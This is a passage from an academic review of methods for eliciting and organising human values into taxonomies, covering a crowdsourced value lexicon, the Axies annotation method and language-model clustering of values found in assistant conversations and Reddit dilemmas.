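In Wilson and colleagues' example, one column contains "service" and the other contains "harmony" and "unity". A worker who changes nothing gets a tree in which harmony and unity form a group and service stands alone. Dragging "harmony" under "service" groups those two and leaves unity alone. Putting all three words in one column, or each in its own column, makes them three equal branches, because the program removes any branching point that has only one branch. A worker could also pair service with unity, so three words allow four different trees.

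The choice matters because a category's score counts every word beneath it. Suppose a uHelp member often writes that she wants harmony among her neighbours but never mentions help. She will score highly on a category that includes helping people if harmony is grouped with service, but not if it is grouped with unity.

Five workers do each task. If at least three produce the same grouping, the program accepts it. Otherwise five more workers do the task, and the program accepts the most common grouping among all ten, breaking ties at random. It ignores the names and order of the columns when it compares answers. It then gives each group the name most common among the workers who chose the accepted grouping.

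On average, 53% of workers chose the winning arrangement, and 11% of the winners were decided by a tie-break. This is more agreement than it may seem, because even four boxes allow 14 different trees and only exact matches count. But workers could approve the computer's draft unchanged, so some of the agreement may reflect the draft. Workers who picked the winning arrangement also earned a bonus. The team advertised it to encourage sensible answers, but it also gave workers a reason to guess what others would choose rather than sort the words as they thought best.

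### Adding related words

People can write about a value without using any of the 376 original words, so the program next searched for related words. For each point in the tree, it averaged the embeddings of all the words beneath that point and listed the 100 words closest to the average as candidates.

Some candidate words appear on the lists of several categories. The program goes through each category's list from the closest word to the furthest and accepts a word if no other category lists it. It also accepts a word if the only other categories that list it are broader or narrower ones on the same branch, since a word for family can also be a word for relationships. If a category elsewhere in the tree also lists the word, the word goes to the category it is closer to. The other category has then "collided" and accepts no more words.

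Suppose the friends category lists, in order, "buddy", "pal", "companion" and "mate", and "companion" is closer to marriage. Friends keeps "buddy" and "pal" but loses "companion" and "mate", even if no other category lists "mate". The rule keeps categories distinct but drops some useful words.

### What the tests found

Wilson and colleagues first applied the lexicon to posts from Reddit communities with an obvious subject. Religion words made up 6.26% of the text in a Christian community and less than 1% in each of the other ten. Wealth words were most common in a community about money. The society category was less informative because its words made up between 2% and 5% of the text in every community.

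In the second test, judges saw five words from one category and an intruder from another, and had two guesses to identify the intruder. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time. The judges found the intruder in 81% of cases on average, and in every case for the art category, so most categories contain words that people recognise as belonging together.

The third test is closer to how an agent would use the lexicon. Judges saw a category's name and two Reddit posts, and chose the post that better expressed the category. One post was among the five that scored highest for that category, and the other was from either the five lowest or five in the middle. On average, judges chose the high-scoring post over a low-scoring one 72% of the time and over a middle-scoring one 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows some of the 48 categories.

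| Category | Found the intruder | Chose high over low | Chose high over middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Siblings | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wealth | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Honesty | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Order | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Work-ethic | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Justice | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Helping-others | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Respect | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
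| Average of all 48 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Chance | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Respect did badly throughout. Its words were only weakly related, and when judges compared a post that scored high for respect with one that scored low, they chose the low-scoring post 89% of the time. The results for helping-others are more worrying for an app like uHelp. Its words are clearly related, yet judges usually thought the low-scoring post expressed helping better. People can evidently help, or ask for help, without using words about helpfulness. Each result rests on only five trials with ten judges each, so a few unusual posts could have distorted any one category's score. Wilson and colleagues concluded that unreliable categories such as order and work-ethic may need to be removed.

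Counting words caused part of the problem. A follow-up, *Measuring Personal Values in Cross-Cultural User-Generated Content* (Shen, Wilson and Mihalcea, 2019), kept the lexicon but averaged the embeddings of all the words in a category, did the same for each post, and scored the post by how close the two averages were. A post could therefore score high for helping without containing any of the listed words. Judges now agreed with the scores 98% of the time when comparing high-scoring posts with low-scoring ones, and 81% of the time when comparing high-scoring posts with middle-scoring ones. The improvement suggests that many of the categories were already usable, but it is little evidence of whether the crowd had arranged them well. None of these tests compared the crowd's tree with the computer's draft or with a flat list of the same words.

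### One vote, two reasonable trees

Some ties had no right answer. In one task, workers had to arrange "daughter", "wife", "girlfriend", "husband", "partner", "spouse" and "marriage". Three workers grouped "daughter" with "wife" and "girlfriend", and "husband", "partner" and "spouse" with "marriage", apparently sorting by gender. Three others sorted by type of relationship, with all the romantic partners in one group and "daughter" outside it. The program picked one of these trees at random.

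Both arrangements make sense, but the vote keeps only one and doesn't record that there was another. Anyone who uses the finished tree can't tell that arrangement from one that all the workers chose. Wilson acknowledges that running the program again with the same answers from the same workers could produce a different tree. He suggests either breaking ties in favour of the computer's draft or keeping both arrangements, but he didn't test either option. Favouring the draft would make the outcome repeatable but no more representative.

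Clear majorities can also produce a tree that no single worker would have drawn, because the crowd votes separately at each branching point. One part of the tree may be sorted by gender and another by type of relationship. Jain, Seo and colleagues (2016) found such differences in sorting principle in *It's just a matter of perspective(s)*, where they asked 20 crowd workers to group 25 pictures of shapes. 85% sorted by shape, 10% by colour and 5% by size. Even those who sorted by shape differed in detail, with some keeping all polygons together and others separating rectangles from triangles. A vote that requires exact matches treats these two answers as a disagreement, although one is only a finer version of the other.

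Jain and colleagues work out which answers could come from the same tree, and build their result from the largest compatible set. This avoids mixing sorting principles and uses both coarse and fine answers. The people who sorted by colour or size still don't affect the result.

Sun, Fox and colleagues (2015), in *Building Hierarchies of Concepts via Crowdsourcing*, avoid choosing a single tree. Their system asks simple questions, such as whether an orange is a type of fruit, and keeps a probability for every possible tree. Each potential link from a parent *i* to a child *j* has a weight *W*(*i*, *j*), and the probability of a tree *T* is

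*P*(*T*) = (product of *W*(*i*, *j*) over all links in *T*) / *Z*

where *Z* is the sum of the same product over all possible trees, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer changes the weights and makes trees that agree with it more likely. The system stores weights because it could not list the trees themselves: five concepts can form 1,296 trees, and ten can form more than two billion.

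For the family words, this approach could give both arrangements similar probabilities, so an agent would at least know that the question was open. But two equally probable trees may mean that everyone finds both acceptable, or that half the people insist on one and half on the other. In the second case, a multi-agent system needs both trees and a record of who uses which. Neither team designed its method for values, where the difference between indifference and disagreement matters more than it does for shapes or fruit.

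### Limits of the finished tree

Each worker saw only a small part of the tree, so none could notice when two distant branches belonged together. Wilson and colleagues corrected this by moving a few branches by hand. Many of the names that workers had given to groups were poor, so the researchers also replaced a number of them. These changes were probably necessary, but as a result some of the labels and the links between distant branches reflect the judgement of three researchers. An engineer who reads the label "respect" cannot tell whether the crowd or the researchers chose it.

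Pooling the original words hid differences between countries. If people in Kenya and India both answered "family", the word entered the collection once, without a record of where it came from or how many people had named it. In his thesis, Wilson compared 551 American and 551 Indian writers, looking for links between the values they described and what they had done that week. Only the link between family and child care appeared in both countries. Americans who wrote about hard work tended to write about chores, while Indians who did so tended to write about leisure at home. Some links may have narrowly missed the statistical threshold in one country, so the two groups may be more alike than these results suggest. Even so, the same value word seems to go with different behaviour in different places, which a single pooled tree cannot represent.

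The branches also don't show whether one value is a more specific version of another, because the workers only judged which words belong together. Their groups include siblings, animals and art, which are things people care about rather than ideals that guide their choices. Lower levels of the tree contain narrower words, but no description of what would count as meeting the value.

The tree does not record how important any value is to anyone, and counting how often people mention each value can give a misleading estimate. When Shen and colleagues compared blogs with the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, they found that people felt less secure in their neighbourhoods in countries whose bloggers wrote more about security. They suggest that people may write more about values that seem under threat. If so, an assistant that counted mentions would mistake a user's temporary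 worry about safety for a lasting change in priorities.

Grounding is missing as well, because the lexicon, like the text classifiers, links value labels only to words.

The procedure can sort any set of words, not only general values. A developer could have uHelp's single mothers sort words from their own answers, then do the same with the volunteers. That would keep the two communities' results separate, but their different ideas of fairness would probably still have the same label.

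## Axies: finding the values of one context from people's opinions

Wilson and colleagues' crowd workers sorted words without context, so their tree cannot show that two communities mean different things by "fairness". *Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that starts from whole opinions about one subject and produces a written definition of each value. The name comes from the Greek word for values. A small group of annotators reads opinions and decides which values lie behind them, while software chooses which opinions they read and which values they compare. The researchers think that only people can judge whether a value is relevant, but that people find it hard to think about values in the abstract, so the method gives them concrete opinions to reason from.

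*What Values should an Agent Align with?*, a follow-up by Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, compared the lists that Axies produced with Schwartz's ten original values. The two studies overlap, and the follow-up increased the number of participants from 60 to 80.

### The opinions

Axies needs a collection of texts, such as forum posts, in which people reveal their values, whether or not they name them. The team tested it on two Dutch consultations from spring 2020. One was the survey on lifting Covid-19 restrictions that includes the remark about loneliness in nursing homes. In the other, residents of the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân advised on how it should switch to renewable energy. In both, a public authority offered participants a set of policy options, explained the likely effects of each, and asked which combination they would recommend within the limits it faced. Participants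 could add reasons for their choices, and the team used these reasons as the opinions.

Not all the annotators were fluent in Dutch, so the team translated the opinions into English by machine. After removing entries that contained only punctuation or words like "the", they had 59,461 opinions about Covid-19 and 3,221 about energy. Participants didn't have to give reasons for their choices, and those who gave none had no influence on the lists.

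### Choosing what to read next

In the first phase, exploration, each annotator works alone and builds a list of values from opinions that the software selects. The order of the opinions matters because no annotator can read all 59,461. The software uses Sentence-BERT, a language model for comparing sentences, to represent each opinion as an embedding of 768 numbers.

Values need embeddings too. An annotator gives each value *v* a name *n* and a set of keywords. The software adds the embedding of the name to the embeddings of all the keywords *k* and scales the sum to length 1:

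*M*(*v*) = (*M*(*n*) + Σ *M*(*k*)) / ‖*M*(*n*) + Σ *M*(*k*)‖

Here *M* is the embedding of a text or a value. If the value is mental health and its keywords are "loneliness" and "stress", its embedding points in a direction between the embeddings of all three terms. The software can then measure the cosine distance between any value and any opinion.

It picks the next opinion by a rule called farthest-first traversal. Each unread opinion *o* has a score *d*(*o*), which is its distance from the nearest thing already covered. For a given annotator, this includes every opinion that anyone in her group has seen and every value on her own list. The software shows her the opinion with the highest score. When she has dealt with it, the software updates the scores of the rest:

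*d*(*o*) = the smallest of: the old *d*(*o*); the distance from *o* to the opinion just shown; the distance from *o* to each value she has just added

All scores start at infinity, and the software breaks ties at random, so the first opinion is a random one. Suppose it is the remark about loneliness in nursing homes, and the annotator adds the value mental health. Three invented opinions remain:

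| Unread opinion | Distance to the opinion just shown | Distance to "mental health" | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandparents miss their grandchildren | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Cafés are going bankrupt | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Young people need festivals | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The annotator sees the opinion about cafés next and adds economic prosperity to her list. If the other two opinions are both more than 0.4 away from the café opinion and from the new value, their scores stay the same, and she sees the opinion about festivals next. But if another member of her group has meanwhile read an opinion 0.1 away from the festival opinion, the festival opinion's score drops to 0.1 and she sees the one about grandparents instead. This keeps members of a group from reading similar opinions.

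The rule makes a rare concern as likely to reach the list as a common one, which protects minorities. For the same reason, the finished list doesn't show how many people hold each value. The rule also favours opinions that are unusual for uninteresting reasons, such as a garbled translation.

After reading each opinion, the annotator can add a value, change the name or keywords of an existing one, or move on. A new value doesn't have to appear in the text. When she types a name, the software suggests the five most similar words as keywords, using a different set of embeddings that places synonyms close together and opposites far apart.

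She decides when to stop, though the researchers advise continuing until several new opinions in a row have left the list unchanged, which qualitative researchers call saturation. To help her judge this, a chart shows one bar for each opinion she has read. The bar's length shows the opinion's score, and its colour shows what she did in response. Because the highest scores come first, every unread opinion is at least as close to something already covered as the last one she read. This suggests that she has missed little only to the extent that the embeddings capture values. Two people can write nearly the same sentence about face masks, one out of concern for others and the other out of respect for rules, and the embeddings may not separate them. Before she finishes, she can also retrieve unread opinions that are close to a particular value and use them to refine it.

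### Merging the lists

In the second phase, consolidation, the group meets to combine its individual lists into one. Three annotators with 35 values between them would have 595 pairs to compare. The software shows the most similar pair first because those two values are the most likely to be duplicates, and each merge leaves fewer pairs to compare.

The annotators who wrote the two values explain them to the others, and the software can show the opinions that prompted them again. If the group decides that both values express the same concept, it merges them under one name. Otherwise it keeps both, and can reword them to make the difference clearer. A pair left unchanged does not come up again. The annotators can also choose pairs themselves, and they stop when they consider the list settled.

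They then check each value against five of the six features that Schwartz attributes to values. They skip the sixth, that values hold across situations, because Axies is meant to find values for one context. Finally, they write a "defining goal" for each value, which describes what holding that value means in that context.

A value's defining goal can distinguish it from another value with the same label. One group's goal for fairness in the Covid-19 context was that measures should apply to everyone, without discrimination by age or region. The other group's goal for fairness in the energy context was a proper division of benefits and responsibilities. In uHelp, the single mothers' list and the volunteers' list could likewise both contain fairness, each with its own goal, so anyone comparing the lists could see how the two values differ.

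### Four lists

Six annotators tried the method in two groups of three. All were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers working on topics related to values. Each group had two computer scientists and one person with a background in technology and policy, and each group made a list of values for each context.

| Context and group | Values before merging | Values after merging | Final list |
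|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19, group 1 | 35 | 11 | Autonomy, being social, care, control, economic prosperity, enjoyment, fairness, feasibility, nuclear family, safety, well-being |
| Covid-19, group 2 | 32 | 9 | Acceptance of misbehaviour, autonomy, belonging to a group, conformity, economic security, equality, mental health, pleasure, safety and health |
| Energy, group 1 | 40 | 14 | Community, distributional justice, distrust, effectiveness, energy independence, equal opportunities, guidance, innovation, landscape preservation, planning for rainy days, regional benefits, representation, support, sustainability |
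| Energy, group 2 | 37 | 13 | Community, fairness, free market economy, freedom, inevitability, initiative, involvement, local benefit, nature and landscape, organisational leadership, support, technical reliability, technological innovation |

Exploration took each annotator a little over an hour on average, and each merging session took between 105 and 120 minutes. A list therefore took about nine hours of work in total, which a small developer could manage. But working this quickly meant that the annotators read very little. Even at ten seconds per opinion, a group would have seen only about 2% of the Covid-19 opinions. Annotators also differed widely in how finely they divided values. In the second group, one listed 19 values for energy and another listed six.

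Some of the results are hard to recognise as values. Group 2 defined inevitability as the realisation that people must act even when they would prefer not to, and free market economy as a belief about what brings the best results. Feasibility and effectiveness describe a workable policy more than an ideal. All of these passed the check against Schwartz's features. They may still be useful to a policymaker, but it is unclear how a software assistant would promote a value such as inevitability.

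### Usefulness to policymakers

To find out whether the values were specific to their context, Liscio and colleagues asked two policy experts to rate all 57 values, including Schwartz's ten. The experts were graduate students in technology and policy who knew both consultations but had not helped make the lists. They saw the values in random order, with keywords and defining goals. For each value in each context, they rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that knowing citizens' preferences about it would help them make a policy decision.

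The researchers compared the lists using Cliff's delta. Across all pairs of one value from each list, delta is the share in which the first list's value has the higher rating, minus the share in which it has the lower one. It ranges from −1 to 1, and the researchers count anything beyond about 0.47 in either direction as large. For example, a delta of 0.66 with no ties means that the first list's value has the higher rating in 83% of pairs.

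| Lists compared | Delta for Covid-19 decisions | Delta for energy decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 lists against energy lists | 0.82 | −0.85 |
| Covid-19 lists against Schwartz | 0.66 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Energy lists against Schwartz | −0.47 (not significant) | 0.92 |

In each context, the list made for it was clearly more useful than Schwartz's list or the list made for the other context. Schwartz's list came closer to the context-specific list for Covid-19 than for energy. The researchers explain this by the pandemic's effect on many areas of life, whereas energy policy is narrower. The list made for the other context had no advantage over Schwartz's general one. The Covid-19 values did about as well as Schwartz's for energy decisions, and the energy values were rated lower than his for Covid-19 decisions, though that difference could be due to chance.

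The ratings of individual values are much less reliable. Group 1 defined control as having and respecting rules that stop the disease from spreading, yet the experts gave it an average below 3 for Covid-19 decisions and above 3 for energy decisions, which makes little sense. The same two experts had rated the 47 Axies values for the 2021 study. In that study, care and representation scored low in their own contexts, while in the follow-up the low-scoring values were control, representation, technological innovation and equal opportunities. Agreement between the experts after discussing their differences, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.91 in the first study to 0.74 in the second. For Schwartz's values alone it was 0.51.

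The experts' earlier participation causes another problem. They did not know which list a value came from, but they had already rated every value except Schwartz's ten, so they could have recognized those. This does not affect the large gap between the Covid-19 and energy lists, since the experts had seen both. But that gap shows only that values drawn from opinions about a policy help two policy students think about that policy. A software agent choosing between actions might need something else.

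### Clarity and agreement

The other tests used crowd workers from Prolific. Of the 115 who finished the task, the researchers kept the 72 who passed enough attention checks. Each worker received one list and rated how clear each value was, from 1 to 5, and how easy it was to tell certain pairs apart. Workers then labelled opinions with the values on their list, choosing as many as they liked or marking an opinion as expressing none. The researchers drew 100 opinions at random for each context, and three workers per list labelled each opinion.

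The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all annotators give the same labels, 0 when they agree no more than by chance, and negative when they agree less than that. By the usual convention, agreement is "fair" from about 0.2, "moderate" from 0.4 and "substantial" from 0.6. Each average kappa in the table is the mean of the kappas that Liscio reports in his thesis for the individual values.

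| List | Average clarity | Average kappa | Values with at least fair agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19, group 1 | 4.47 | 0.13 | 3 of 11 |
| Covid-19, group 2 | 4.34 | 0.25 | 5 of 9 |
| Energy, group 1 | 3.95 | 0.16 | 5 of 14 |
| Energy, group 2 | 4.29 | 0.23 | 8 of 13 |
| Schwartz, on Covid-19 opinions | 4.58 (both contexts) | 0.06 | 0 of 10 |
| Schwartz, on energy opinions | 4.58 (both contexts) | 0.10 | 2 of 10 |

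Schwartz's values were rated the clearest. Their lead over the energy values was large (a delta of 0.74), but their lead over the Covid-19 values could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that Schwartz's wording has benefited from years of refinement, and that a term such as energy independence is too specialised for many people, whereas everybody was living through the pandemic. Clarity also seems to depend on who wrote the list. The second group's energy values were almost as clear as its Covid-19 values, and most of the shortfall came from the first group's list. That list includes distrust, the only one of the 57 values with an average below 3. Its defining goal is that governments and large companies should not be in charge of solving citizens' problems, which few people would guess from the label.

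Workers could tell most values apart in every list. The share of pairs with an average rating below 3 was 11% for Schwartz's values, 14% for the Covid-19 values and 23% for the energy values, and the differences between lists were not significant. The ratings for Schwartz's values were consistent with their positions on his circle. Conformity and tradition, which are neighbours, scored 1.67, while conformity and self-direction, which are on opposite sides, scored 5.

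When the workers had to use the values, the order reversed, and they applied the context-specific values more often than Schwartz's, with a delta of 0.43 for Covid-19 and 0.36 for energy. List length doesn't explain this, because workers still used the second group's Covid-19 list more, even though it has one value fewer than Schwartz's. Agreement was also higher for the context-specific values, by similar margins (0.43 and 0.39). Evidently, a value can sound clear in a definition and still be hard to find in what people write, which matters for an agent that has to infer its user's values from her messages.

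Agreement was still low. It was below "fair" for 26 of the 47 context-specific values. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of the task for untrained workers, and add that some values appeared too rarely to measure agreement reliably.

The values that scored well were ones a worker could label by recognising the topic, since opinions about them tend to mention money, the view or loneliness. Economic security and landscape preservation both reached 0.63, economic prosperity 0.53 and mental health 0.51. Values that require a judgement about the writer's reasons scored much lower. For Covid-19, the first group's fairness scored 0.14, the second group's equality scored 0.08, and autonomy scored −0.07 in one list and 0.01 in the other. For energy, distributional justice scored −0.03 and fairness 0.14. Context-specific lists may therefore owe part of their advantage to containing more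 topics. The 100 test opinions also came from the collections in which the annotators had found their keywords, so these lists and the opinions shared a vocabulary that Schwartz's list lacked.

This pattern is awkward for a group of agents because assistants in an app like uHelp would often have to settle questions of fairness and autonomy. Three people reading the same sentence agree on those values barely more than they would by guessing.

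### Do two groups find the same values?

A method is more trustworthy if its results don't depend on who applies it. The two groups worked from the same opinions, so the researchers compared their lists by looking at how the crowd workers had used them. They counted a value as applying to an opinion if at least two of the three workers had chosen it. For a value *v*₁ from one list and *v*₂ from the other, with *O*₁ and *O*₂ as the sets of opinions to which they apply, the Jaccard similarity is

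*J*(*v*₁, *v*₂) = |*O*₁ ∩ *O*₂| / |*O*₁ ∪ *O*₂|

This is the number of opinions to which both values apply, divided by the number to which at least one does. Suppose economic prosperity applies to 30 opinions, economic security to 25, and both to 20. At least one applies to 30 + 25 − 20 = 35 opinions, so the similarity is 20/35, or about 0.57. The similarity ranges from 0 for values that never occur together to 1 for values that always do.

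Every value in each group's list had a similarity above zero with at least one value in the other group's list. From this and from reading the lists, the researchers conclude that the lists are consistent, though not identical. Some matches are obvious, such as economic prosperity and economic security. Others pair values with different names but similar meanings, such as planning for rainy days in the first energy list and technical reliability in the second, which both concern preparing for the unexpected.

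However, two lists with little in common could pass this test, because a single shared opinion is enough to give a similarity above zero. If two unrelated values each apply to 20 of the 100 opinions, they would share about four by chance, giving a similarity of 4/36, or 0.11. The probability that they share none is below 1%. If each applies to only ten opinions, they still share at least one about two times out of three. A value can also match any of the nine or more values in the other list, which makes a chance overlap more likely.

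A fairer test would compare the similarities with those found after randomly shuffling the labels, or ask independent judges to match the defining goals. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test consistency statistically and that the finding should be checked with better experiments.

The detailed matches also call for caution. The second group defined fairness in energy policy as the proper division of benefits and responsibilities. That is nearly the same as the first group's distributional justice, the fair distribution of burdens and benefits. Yet the researchers report that the first group captured fairness through equal opportunities and regional benefits instead. Workers' agreement on distributional justice was no better than chance, so the labels may be too noisy to show which match is better.

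The second group's Covid-19 list includes conformity and acceptance of misbehaviour. The first group's list has no value with either name, though its control value also concerns respect for the rules. If one assistant used the first list and another used the second, they could discuss money without much trouble, but they would have to translate between the lists before discussing people who break the rules. Axies was designed to produce one list per context and includes no procedure for reconciling two lists.

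### One general value, several specific ones

The researchers used the same measure to relate the context-specific values to Schwartz's, and most of the overlaps were weak. In the Covid-19 context, achievement and conformity had almost nothing in common with any value in either list, and the same was true of stimulation and tradition in the energy context. The result for conformity is odd because the second group's Covid-19 list also contains a value called conformity, which the group defined as complying with the authorities' rules. Schwartz's conformity is broader and includes not upsetting other people, which may explain the result. But agreement was slightly below zero for both conformity values, so the result could also be noise.

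Schwartz's self-direction and universalism each matched several context-specific values in both energy lists, as did security and benevolence in the first Covid-19 list. Universalism, for example, is defined to cover both equality and the protection of nature, so distributional justice and landscape preservation could each be a form of it. Two people could both score high on universalism yet oppose each other's plans if one wants wind turbines shared equally between villages and the other wants none in the open countryside.

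Liscio and colleagues describe the specific values as a more fine-grained account of the general value within the context, which suggests a hierarchy with one broad value above several narrower ones. But they did not build a tree, and their similarity measure would be a poor guide for building one because it is symmetric. Suppose universalism applies to 40 opinions and landscape preservation applies to ten of those and no others. Landscape preservation then lies entirely within universalism, but their similarity is only 10/40, or 0.25. Two values that each apply to 25 opinions and share ten also score 0.25, although neither contains the other.

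Measuring containment would distinguish the two cases, because all the opinions about landscape preservation are also about universalism, while only a quarter of those about universalism are about landscape preservation. Even containment would not prove that one value is a kind of the other, because one opinion can express two unrelated values. For example, a resident may object to wind turbines because they are both ugly and expensive, even though love for nature and thrift are unrelated.

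The merging phase also loses information that could be used to build a hierarchy. When the annotators discuss a pair of values, they can only decide whether the two are the same or distinct. If one is a more specific version of the other, they must either merge them and lose the specific one or keep both side by side. The second group's value "mental health", for example, has "loneliness", "stress" and "compassion" among its keywords, some of which might have become lower-level values. If the software also let annotators place one value under another, the same discussions could produce a small tree. Because the final lists are flat, an agent cannot infer anything about landscape preservation from its user's concern for sustainability alone.

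### Whose reading of whose opinions

All six annotators and both experts were between 20 and 35, highly educated and living in the Netherlands. The annotators also studied values professionally. A retired farmer in Súdwest-Fryslân might read the same opinions and find values that none of them noticed. The merging discussions correct for one person's peculiarities, but not for assumptions that the whole group shares. Most of the crowd workers were also European, and they rated the lists they were given, so they could not point out missing values.

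Liscio and colleagues did not test how much the software contributes, though they suggest comparing Axies with a version that has no AI components. Three people who read random opinions for an hour and then talked for two hours might produce an equally good list. The farthest-first rule should help most with large collections that contain many near-duplicates, so it may have helped more with the Covid-19 opinions than with the much smaller energy collection. The researchers also did not compare Axies with other ways of finding values, because they knew of none with the same purpose.

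Axies also requires someone to define the context beforehand, and that decision determines whose values count. The Covid-19 opinions came from residents of the Netherlands. The researchers note that the resulting list may not suit healthcare providers, whom they would treat as a separate context. For uHelp, a developer who pooled the messages of the single mothers and the volunteers would probably get a single fairness value with a vague defining goal. Collecting the messages separately would give two fairness values with precise goals, but the developer would have to know in advance that the communities differ. Liscio and colleagues propose making lists for two groups and using the differences between the lists to find out how far the groups' contexts differ. This would require the lists to depend more on the opinions than on the annotators, and the comparison between the two annotator groups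 has not established that they do.

A defining goal such as "Being able to pay and afford what you need" is still only a sentence. It suggests what a program might measure, but nobody has linked it to a household's income or bills. The lists also leave out how important each value is to any given person. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2025), addresses how to estimate individuals' priorities among values.

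Liscio and colleagues published the data and study protocols, and the code for the web application is also public, so other teams can try the method on their own topics. *A Collaborative Platform for Identifying Context-Specific Values* (2021) describes the application. Repeating the work with different people would be especially valuable, although Liscio warns that judgements about values are so subjective that even the same annotators might not reproduce their results.

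Liscio also proposes a database that links values to the contexts in which people found them, so that an agent entering a new setting could look up a suitable list. This would save each community the nine hours of work, but it would bring back some of the drawbacks of a ready-made list. He therefore sees the list only as a starting point. The agent would ask the people there whether the list covers what they care about, and invite them to compare how they each understand the values.

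## Extracting and clustering values with language models

The people who made lists with Axies had time to read only a small share of the opinions. A language model can read every text in a collection and name the values in each. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic did this with 308,210 conversations between people and Claude, the company's assistant. They then arranged the value labels in a hierarchy, again using a language model. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit.

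### From texts to a tree

The analyst gives a language model each text and asks for a one- to four-word label for each value the text expresses. Software then removes duplicate labels and converts each remaining label into an embedding.

A program then groups the labels by k-means clustering. The analyst chooses the number of groups, *k*, in advance. The program places *k* centres among the embeddings, assigns each label to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its labels, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A language model names each group based on its labels. These names become the labels for the next round, which produces fewer, broader groups, and the rounds continue up to the top of the tree.

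Suppose the messages in uHelp yield the labels "lending a hand", "being there for neighbours", "taking turns" and "equal effort". With *k* = 2, the program might put the first two labels in one group and the last two in the other, and the model might name the groups "mutual support" and "fairness". In a larger collection, the next round might merge these groups with "belonging" under the name "community".

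The two teams assign parents to labels differently. Chen and colleagues group the labels with k-means and use each group's name as the parent of the labels in it. Huang and colleagues use the k-means groups only to find candidate parents. A model sees each group along with nearby labels from outside it and proposes broader values, and another step removes duplicates. Each label then goes to the parent that fits it best, so a label near the edge of one group can move to a parent from another. Finally, the model renames every parent to match its final contents. In both studies, the researchers also reviewed the finished groups by hand and rewrote names that were unclear or wrong.

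A formula sets the number of groups at each level:

*n*(*l*) / *n*(*l* − 1) = (*n*(top) / *n*(base))^(1/(*L* − 1))

Here *n*(*l*) is the number of groups at level *l*, *n*(base) the number of labels at the bottom, *n*(top) the number of groups wanted at the top, and *L* the number of levels, including the bottom one. Each level is smaller than the one below it by the same factor. Chen and colleagues had 2,288 labels and wanted four levels with four groups at the top. The ratio is (4/2,288)^(1/3), or about 0.12, so each level has roughly an eighth as many groups as the one below:

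2,288 → 276 → 33 → 4

They report 175, 33 and 4 groups. The lowest level has fewer groups than the 276 that the formula calls for because they merged groups with identical or very similar names. If k-means produced all 276, merging removed more than a third of them. Huang and colleagues had 3,307 labels and five top groups, for which the formula gives about 380, 44 and 5 groups, but they report 266, 26 and 5. Removing duplicate proposals probably explains most of the difference.

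The analyst chooses both *L* and *n*(top), and these choices affect all the levels in between. The table shows the formula's results for the same 2,288 labels under other choices.

| Levels, including the bottom | Groups at the top | Groups at each level above the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 96, 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 276, 33, 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 297, 39, 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 468, 96, 20, 4 |

Chen and colleagues chose four top groups to keep the presentation clear while still covering all the values. That is a sensible reason, but k-means can divide any collection into four groups, so the result is not evidence that values fall into four. The constant ratio also has no basis in how people think about values. Wilson's crowd workers could start as many columns as they thought a branch needed, whereas the formula fixes the total for each level before anyone looks at the labels.

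The four top groups are Achievement & Impact, Benevolence & Connection, Security & Stability, and Exploration & Growth. Chen and colleagues take the groups' close match to Schwartz's four higher-order groups as support for their framework. This support is weaker than it seems, because they had asked for four groups and GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that named them, was almost certainly trained on descriptions of Schwartz's theory. Huang and colleagues asked for five groups and got a different division: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective and personal values. The two studies also used very different texts, so the number of groups may not be the main reason for the difference.

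### Values an assistant shows

Huang and colleagues started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, most of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A smaller Claude model rated how much subjective judgement each conversation required on a four-point scale. A question about a chemical formula would rate at the bottom, and one about whether to leave a city job for a rural homestead at the top. The researchers kept the 44% of conversations rated in the upper half of the scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values that the assistant had shown in each one. For example, if a user complained that their job suited them badly and the assistant suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

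To protect privacy, no researcher read these conversations, and the software discarded any label that came from only one or a few conversations. A community that used this method on its members' messages would gain privacy but could lose the values of its smallest minorities. Axies, by contrast, protects rare concerns.

The resulting hierarchy describes how Claude answered, not what its users value. If a user asks for a prayer and Claude writes one, the method may list "religious devotion" among the assistant's values. Huang and colleagues discuss this problem but don't resolve it. They collected users' values separately and counted only those that users stated outright. They found none in 54.9% of the conversations, and the hierarchy excludes the 2,483 labels from the rest.

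Claude and its users expressed quite different values. Claude most often expressed helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations) and professionalism (22.9%), while users most often expressed authenticity (3.8%) and efficiency (2.6%). Sometimes their values were opposites, as when users valued deception and Claude tended to respond with "ethical integrity" and "honesty". In a separate sample, Claude repeated one of the user's values in about 20% of the conversations where it supported the user, but in only 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted. This hierarchy therefore mostly reflects the values of good service, so it would be a poor guide for a developer who wants to know what people care about.

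The method is more informative about how an assistant's values change with the task. "Healthy boundaries" came up unusually often in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events, and "human agency" in conversations about the ethics of technology. To decide what counts as unusually often, Huang and colleagues compared the observed number of mentions, *O*, with the number *E* that they would expect if values and tasks were unrelated:

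*r* = (*O* − *E*) / √(*E*(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

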